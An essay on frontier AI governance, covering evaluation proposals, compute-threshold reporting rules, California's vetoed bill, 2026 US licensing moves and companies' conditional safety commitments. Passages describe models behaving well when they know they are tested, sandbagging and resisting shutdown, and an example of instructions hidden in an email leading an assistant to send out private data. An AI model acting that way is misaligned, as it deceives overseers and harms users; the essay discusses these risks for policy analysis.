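Those comments gave the paper's ideas a possible way into the guidance, but nothing definite has come of them so far. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that consultation on the second draft closed in March 2025. NIST was apparently still processing the comments that December, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even if finalized, the practices would be voluntary, and because the draft focuses on misuse, it leaves out much of what alignment evaluations are for.

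### Alignment, audits and the decision to release

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. A model may answer that it does not mind being shut down, but behave differently when it has a real chance to prevent a shutdown. They therefore wanted tests in a wide range of situations, traps that give the model a chance to misbehave, and research into the model's internal workings. Ideally, evaluators would be highly confident that even a very capable model was not dangerously misaligned.

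Current policies require less. OpenAI lists five kinds of claim it could make about protection from a misaligned model. Only one is that the model has good values; the others include that the model cannot act autonomously and that monitoring would catch it. Google DeepMind regularly assesses misalignment risk once a model passes the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and these assessments "may" take the model's tendencies into account. Anthropic goes further and promises alignment evaluations for every model covered by its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

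There are good reasons to accept other evidence. If nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is aligned, it is useful for a company to limit what the model can reach. But those limits might fail against a more capable model, and then its tendencies would matter a great deal. After the events of August 2026, OpenAI moved some way back towards the 2023 proposal, announcing that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

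Companies have also kept control over outside checks. OpenAI promises independent tests of dangerous capabilities only if it considers deeper testing warranted, and only "when available and feasible". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's current policy, finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

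The 2023 paper proposed that a model posing an extreme risk should stay unreleased, and nothing in it suggests an exception for models that are no worse than their rivals. This rule has also become a matter of company judgment. In December 2025, nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. These are real constraints, at least on paper, but each company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its decision can depend on other companies' models. Google DeepMind, for example, may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards.

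Anthropic has moved away from a firm rule. In its first policy, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

### What a test cannot show

Shevlane and colleagues considered evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they listed six limitations of their proposal. The last was "overtrust", the risk that people would put too much faith in the results and release a risky model. Testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has imagined, and a model may later gain tools that did not exist during the test. Some capabilities appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones cannot reveal them. Others go unnoticed for a long time. For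 example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

Testing can also do harm. A published method for drawing out a dangerous capability could help an attacker. If a developer trains a model on the tests, deliberately or by accident, good results are no longer evidence of safety. Shevlane and colleagues compared deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They also warned that a similar problem could develop gradually if developers keep rejecting training methods whose models fail the tests, since this may favor methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

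The GPT-3 example points to a more basic objection, that a test can show a model has an ability but cannot rule that ability out. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times to break into a well-defended server, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the testers would still see 100 failures more than a third of the time. A criminal who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The testers could make more attempts, but these would not show what a cleverer prompt or better tools might achieve next year. This weakness matters because companies often rely on negative results when they decide to release a model with ordinary safeguards.

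OpenAI accepts that any one-time test is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, but argues that testers can still estimate what a realistic attacker would achieve. The company tests versions of a model that rarely refuse, at the highest settings and with the best tools available. This is a sensible standard for misuse, where attackers have limited skill and money, as long as the company repeats the tests when techniques improve.

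Another response is to leave a margin for error. The UK government suggested setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company acts before its model reaches the dangerous level. But nobody knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research with its models. If its own researchers are not working much faster, that is fairly good evidence that the model cannot yet greatly accelerate the field. Tests for weapons advice are less conclusive, because an outside attacker might put more effort into getting it from a model than the company's testers did.

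Companies can also shift the burden of proof from showing that a model is dangerous to showing that it is safe. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a positive case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 partly because it could not show that Astra lacked critical capabilities, although it had not shown that Astra had them. This approach weakens the objection considerably, but as models improve, companies will be able to rule out fewer dangers, and each one they cannot rule out becomes a reason for delay.

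All these replies work less well if the model is trying to mislead the testers. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model aware of being in a test could behave well on purpose. A model could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either getting such a model to perform fully or using a cautious upper estimate of what it could do if it tried. But tests of behavior cannot supply an upper estimate. This is one reason Shevlane and colleagues wanted researchers to study how a model produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

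## Regulating frontier AI

Shevlane and colleagues wrote mainly for companies. Six weeks later, in July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote about what governments could do. Four of the 24 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two worked at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and two came from a law firm. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to be inadequate for the most dangerous models and wanted governments to start work on a regulatory system, but they were much less sure how strict it should be. Under the paper's disclaimer, they did not commit their employers to these views, though OpenAI lists the paper among its own publications.

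### What "frontier" means

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personalized disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they had in mind come before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

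The definition excluded narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, researchers had used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and obtained more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought separate, targeted rules would suit such systems better.

"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law, and its authors did not all agree on it. Some preferred to define frontier AI as development that pushes beyond existing capabilities, because a regulator could then apply the rules without first judging how dangerous a model was.

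The meaning that caught on is closer to this alternative, and danger is no longer part of it. Shevlane and colleagues had used "frontier" in a similar sense in May, before the July paper, but the term spread quickly in the months after it. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum later in July. In September the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and for its November summit it defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, uses the same definition and calls it a moving benchmark. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls "frontier models" jargon with a "sketchy origin story". The July paper probably helped to popularize the term, but the companies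 and officials who adopted it were in close contact, so it is hard to say who took it from whom.

### Why rules for users may come too late

In 2023, many existing and proposed AI rules covered particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the worst risks.

Anderljung and colleagues called one difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. Skeptics had already called these jumps a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring. A test that marks each sum only right or wrong, for example, can make steady progress look like a jump. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what people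 care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would have predicted the jump. This is a good answer for regulators, because a measure that can be identified only in hindsight is little use as a warning.

Even a known danger is hard to contain once the public can use the model. The paper calls this the deployment safety problem. Users find prompts that get around a model's refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out its owner's private data. The developer often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the difference is what the user does with the answer.

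The proliferation problem is that models can spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta offered researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week users had posted the weights online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.

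The three problems make each other worse. A company might release a model openly, learn six months later that it can help design a pathogen, and have no way to recall it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to begin while the model is still in development.

### Standards, reporting and a cautious word for licenses

"Frontier AI Regulation" first proposed a process for setting safety standards that would involve researchers, academics and consumer representatives as well as companies. It also suggested some initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for "controllability", meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would examine the model too. The results would determine how the company could release it. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. A model with uncertain risks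 might be released under close monitoring for perhaps 12 months. If the company could not reduce a model's severe risks with enough confidence, it would not release the model and should consider deleting it.

There is decent evidence that this part reached British officials, whose voluntary guidance of October 2023 cites the paper and shares its term "controllability".

The second block was information for regulators, which could come from voluntary disclosure, compulsory registration and reporting, audits or whistleblowers. The third was a way to make companies comply. Anderljung and colleagues described options from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority that could publicize violations, impose fines and, for the worst offenders, deny access to the market.

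"Frontier AI Regulation" treated licensing, the strictest option it discussed, with great caution. A deployment license would resemble drug approval: the developer would have to show that a model met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development license would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies can use it internally. The United States already requires special certification for testing experimental aircraft and registration for handling certain dangerous pathogens.

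Anderljung and colleagues explained how licensing could work without fully recommending it. They considered licenses justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and feared that requiring them for the models of 2023 would be excessive. They also worried about fixing immature standards in law and entrenching the companies that got licenses first. Officials, they warned, might abuse the power to hold back a model, or rely so heavily on industry expertise that companies could shape the rules in their own favor.

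### The price of a broad coalition

A critic who shared the fear of catastrophe soon complained online that the proposals were unambitious. The critic found the paper halfhearted about licensing and objected that it did not include government oversight of training runs or explain when to stop one. The critic also thought fines and public shaming were hopelessly weak against a danger that might kill everyone, and suspected that the writers had toned down what they really feared.

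Two of them replied, neither speaking for the group. Justin Bullock accepted that the tools were not ambitious. He explained that the group had looked instead for next steps that people from companies, universities and nonprofits could all accept, and he thought it significant that they had found some. But he objected that the passages on development licenses allow for oversight of training, and the text supports him.

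Markus Anderljung thought governments would need to license or approve deployments, and ideally the decision to train particularly risky models. Cloud companies might have to check that customers buying large amounts of computing power held the right license. He acknowledged that having many co-authors on a contentious subject often weakens the recommendations, but he considered the coalition worth this drawback. He also thought that loud calls from industry for strict regulation could backfire, because people would suspect an ulterior motive.

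Authors rarely admit this in public, and the admission is good evidence that the paper asks for less than one of its lead authors wanted. Not every cautious passage was necessarily a compromise, since other authors may have wanted no more than the text says. The critic answered that other broad groups, including Shevlane and colleagues, had agreed on stronger proposals. The comparison is a little unfair because Shevlane and colleagues mostly asked companies to test their own models and act on the results, and rivals can agree on that more easily than on giving a government the power to forbid a release.

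### Reporting above a line

The proposal for reporting requirements produced the quickest result. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on their most powerful models. They had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the model weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

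These lines are compute thresholds. To estimate where a model falls, multiply its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by its training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

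6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just above the line. With 16 trillion tokens the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have nothing to report. Either version would be far above the European Union's line of 10²⁵, where the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as one of several options, but made no definite recommendation. The threshold is simple, and a developer can calculate before training begins whether a model will cross it. It also spares small companies and academics, because Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this much computation would cost nearly $100 million or more.

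Computation is an imperfect measure of capability because the same amount produces a more capable model every year. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, a model as capable as the one in the example would take only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations after three years, well below the threshold. Good data can also reduce the computation needed. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, its total would drop to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

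A fixed compute threshold also misses much of what happens after a model's initial training. One company could release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another could train it for 2 × 10²⁵ more, taking an already public model over the threshold. New tools and prompts can make a model more capable without further training. A dangerous narrow system, like the one that found the toxic molecules, might never come near the threshold, and a model that exceeds it can be harmless.

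Anderljung and colleagues recognized several of these problems and suggested partial fixes. The threshold could fall automatically as new models did better on standard tests. Openly released models could face light requirements at a tenth or a hundredth of the main threshold. The order's lower threshold for biological models was a similar fix. With such adjustments, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but it gives little indication of which ones are dangerous.

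There is much better evidence of influence on this order than on the White House commitments. The paper and the order both use 10²⁶, which is some evidence, though it was also an obvious choice for anyone who wanted a round figure above every existing model. The wording is stronger evidence. The order's definition of the models it covered lists three of the paper's four dangers in the same sequence, leaving out disinformation. Anderljung and colleagues had written of "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order has "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen such similar wording independently.

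So the drafters had probably read the paper, or got the language from somebody close to it. This doesn't prove that the paper caused the reporting duty, because the White House had been negotiating with the companies since before the summer and might have required reports anyway. The paper was most likely the source of part of the definition, and perhaps of the number.

The order did much less about proliferation. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested holding back the open release of potentially dangerous models until developers could show that it was safe. The order only required the Commerce Department to consult the public about open model weights and report to the president within 270 days (Federal Register, 2023).

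President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports a few months earlier but never finalized it. The federal reporting requirement ended, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since put the 10²⁶ threshold into state law.

### California's vetoed bill

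California had tried to go further in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have sued violators.

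California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have written into law parts of all three building blocks proposed in "Frontier AI Regulation": safety standards, registration and reporting, and compliance mechanisms. The bill stopped short of licensing, since developers would not have needed official approval before releasing a model. Legislators also dropped an early plan for a state office devoted to frontier models.

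Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much the same about compute thresholds. But this objection is at least as good a reason to add rules for dangerous small models as to have none for large ones. Newsom was also under heavy pressure from the industry. Although OpenAI employees had co-written the 2023 paper, the company opposed the bill and argued that such regulation belonged at the federal level.

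The evidence that the paper shaped SB 1047 is fairly weak. Both of the bill's figures, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, appear in the paper, which gives the second as the rough price of the first. But by 2024 the 10²⁶ figure was already in Biden's order, and the $100 million figure follows from it. The bill also includes audits and whistleblower protection, but both ideas had circulated since the joint papers of 2018 and 2020. The paper may have made the bill easier to defend, but no shared wording links the two as closely as the phrase about deception links the paper to Biden's order.

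### Access before release

Licensing returned to American policy in 2026, under an administration that had promised to avoid it. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework for such models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Defense One (2026), the period was 90 days in an earlier outline, and a stricter version of the order collapsed after companies complained of overregulation.

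Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified test of their cyber capabilities. There is no compute threshold, so a small, efficient model could still qualify. In one respect, this is closer than Biden's order to what Anderljung and colleagues wanted, because it depends on what a model can do. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, it requires a model that is far enough along to test, and outsiders cannot check it because it is classified.

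The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from the public and restored them on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a broad release in July.

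In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls the result licensing in practice. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but that together the steps let the government decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional. The center leans left, but a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

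Conner's description seems fair, because for these two companies, that summer, the government's consent was in effect a condition of a normal release. OpenAI did agree to the delay, though, and no law required it to ask permission. According to the article in Just Security, courts would quickly stop any mandatory system without a statute behind it. But the Commerce Department used export control law, a different power from anything in the June order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use unprecedented, while Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible and the facts unclear.

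The administration's control over AI models differs from ordinary licensing, in which a drug company, for example, knows what evidence the regulator wants and can challenge a refusal. The administration completed its framework for AI models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* which models the framework covered and who could see it. Conner accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Mythos, but worries that a president could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, or give a political party early access. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

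Anderljung and colleagues deserve little credit or blame for this arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested licensing to the Senate two months before their paper, and the immediate cause in 2026 was Mythos. They had envisioned public standards first and permission afterwards, with checks against the political abuse that Conner fears. The government has adopted the permission step without the standards or the checks.

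Some of the industry now wants the legal basis that the arrangement lacks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was one of the 24 people who wrote the 2023 paper, which went no further than calling licenses an option for the riskiest systems.

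## Conditional safety commitments and the Seoul summit

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of conditional commitments. Anthropic tried it, two of its rivals published their own versions, and only then did a large group sign a joint text, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Most of the proposals described so far took almost the opposite route, beginning with a broad group of authors and reaching companies or governments later.

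A conditional commitment is a pledge of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. Shevlane and colleagues had argued four months earlier that test results should affect what companies train and release. Anthropic went further by writing down in advance which capabilities would count as dangerous and what it would do if a model had them.

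This kind of pledge suits people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. A skeptic who thinks no model will ever help anyone make a biological weapon can sign it without expecting to have to act on it. Someone who expects such a model next year gets a promise of protection before it arrives. The weakness is that a company has to recognize that its model has reached the threshold, and it has commercial reasons not to.

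### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's rule on known chemical and biological weapons is a good example because the company has had to apply it. The rule addresses the risk that a model gives someone with modest training help they would otherwise lack. The current wording sets the threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that can only recite textbook facts about viruses is well below this threshold.

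The company then tests the model, starting with quick question sets. If the model does badly on them, the company can argue that the risk is low and release the model with ordinary safeguards. If it does well, the testers need slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory trial of how much the model helps people.

Once Anthropic can no longer make a good case that the model is below the threshold, it has to apply safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI models, called classifiers, screen users' prompts and the main model's answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. It also has to protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

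Anthropic originally promised that the last step would be a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. The pause gave the rule commercial force because unfinished safety work could then delay a product.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that it had to. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. A conditional commitment ought to lead a company to take precautions when the tests are unclear, as Anthropic did.

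The company also narrowed the rule that month. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The previous version had made an exception only for those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was a jailbreak available to many users, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but relaxing a requirement shortly before having to meet it invites suspicion.

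### Three policies in eight months

OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It graded each model's risk from low to critical in several areas. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit.

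All three companies now have a threshold for models that help people with little expertise or money make biological or chemical weapons, but they define that help differently. The table uses Anthropic's current policy and, for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the wording in METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model helps with | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
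| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons | Not stated (for novel weapons, a world with only the AI models of 2023) |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with added harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

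The last column matters because it sets the baseline for comparison. If a company compared each new model with the best one already available, each might add too little help to cross the threshold, even if the additions were large in total. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, prevents this.

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish theirs "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight. A company's account of its own influence is weak evidence, and both rivals had other reasons to publish. Their employees had worked on the 2023 paper about evaluations, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its summit that November. But the British guidance of October 2023 recommended "responsible capability scaling", a phrase that officials probably adapted from the name of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic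 and METR most likely influenced the form of the later policies, even if OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have published something anyway.

OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. Models that reach the "High" threshold now need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 version also graded models after safeguards were applied. The new framework also lets OpenAI take rivals' releases into account, which is a clearer retreat.

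*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. This is a serious weakness, because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk binds a company very little if nobody has decided how much is sufficient.

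Google DeepMind has also revised its framework, most recently with version 3.1 in April 2026. METR describes version 3.0 as having critical levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment.

### What the companies signed in Seoul

The UK government published the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. One paragraph condenses the White House pledges of 2023, from red teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges. Most of the rest follows the logic of the companies' own policies.

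Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It would describe how it planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The commitments also cover responsibilities within the company and openness towards governments and the public.

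The companies' strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The promise covers development as well as release, whereas nothing in the White House commitments obliged a company to stop work.

Companies can get around this promise in several ways. Each company sets its own thresholds, which nobody else has to approve, although it should seek advice from trusted bodies, including its home government where appropriate. It can define the thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The word "cannot" could allow a company to keep training a model if it expects to find a safeguard before release. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops,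 as long as they explain the change publicly.

The easiest commitment for outsiders to check was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, records which signatories have done so. The table below combines this list with METR's December 2025 findings on which policies have conditions for halting work.

| What the company had published | Signatories |
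|---|---|
| A policy with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A policy with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| A policy with conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| A policy with neither | Cohere |
| A related document, but no policy on severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No policy | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

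Only six of the twenty signatories had policies that covered both parts of the Seoul promise. None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, had published a policy when METR compiled its list, though some companies may have published one since.

The summit still had a considerable effect. Only three of the twelve policies existed beforehand, and the other nine companies published theirs after a joint pledge that required it by a deadline two governments had set. The idea for such policies had come from ARC Evals and Anthropic, but the pledge probably caused several of the nine, because companies such as Naver and G42 had no other obvious reason to write a policy on catastrophic risk at that moment. The evidence that the pledge had influence is better than the evidence for most of the joint papers.

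### How much the policies commit companies to

METR also checked the twelve policies for seven elements besides conditions for halting work. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine specify when or how often the company will test its models. Only seven include a plan for drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests. This is a serious gap, because a model can easily score below a threshold if the test doesn't draw out everything it can do.

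METR recorded whether an element was present without grading it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They took their standards partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and published quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyzes risks, what safeguards it uses and how it governs the process.

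Under a much stricter standard for conditional commitments than the usual one, a company would first state the most risk it was willing to accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, if a model correctly answers 70% of a set of expert virology questions, the company's classifiers might have to block 99.9% of the attacks in a fixed test. The company would also explain why that block rate keeps the risk below its limit, and it would pause if its classifiers fell short.

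Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall. Governance had the widest gap, with a median of 20% against 75% for the best practices combined. Because all twelve policies nonetheless have some form of accountability, METR's count is not very informative by itself.

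Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The measures against losing control of a model were mostly research plans. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail a senior officer responsible for risk.

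The percentages call for some caution. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also lead author of the risk management framework behind its criteria, so SaferAI was grading companies against its own idea of good practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires.

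Anthropic, for example, has admitted to small lapses. In a log of revisions to its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

The study's criticism of discretionary language does not depend on the scores. If a company writes only that it "may consider" a pause, outsiders cannot show that it broke its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They concluded that the policies may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. This matters more now that laws in California and Europe rely on such documents.

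### Anthropic gives up the pause

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that earned it the top score. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause. The company now promises to delay its models only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that a model was dangerous, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. It cited a report from RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

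Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and written easy requirements for the higher safety levels, which it had left largely undefined. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders lose the promise either way, but dropping it openly is better because they at least know it is gone.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reviewed four hopes it had for the policy in 2023. The first was that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. By its account they did, and the classifiers for ASL-3 were one result. The second was that rivals would adopt similar policies and lawmakers would draw on them, and both have happened. The third was that reaching a threshold would convince other companies and governments of the danger. This happened only to a limited extent, and Anthropic's test results did not persuade other companies to take burdensome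 measures. The fourth was that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time safety required more than one company could do, but in early 2026 Anthropic saw little sign of this.

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic reports publicly on its progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal with an automated system on October 6, nearly three months early.

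It is too soon to tell whether Anthropic will work as hard to meet public goals as it did to meet a condition for launching models. The company chose a goal it had "moderate confidence" of reaching and then assessed the result itself.

The other new document is the risk report, which brings together what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards exist and how much risk remains. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for eight separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model. A case laid out like this is more useful to critics than a bare statement that a model is below a threshold, because they can challenge each step. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk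 Report* had already done this for the February report, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

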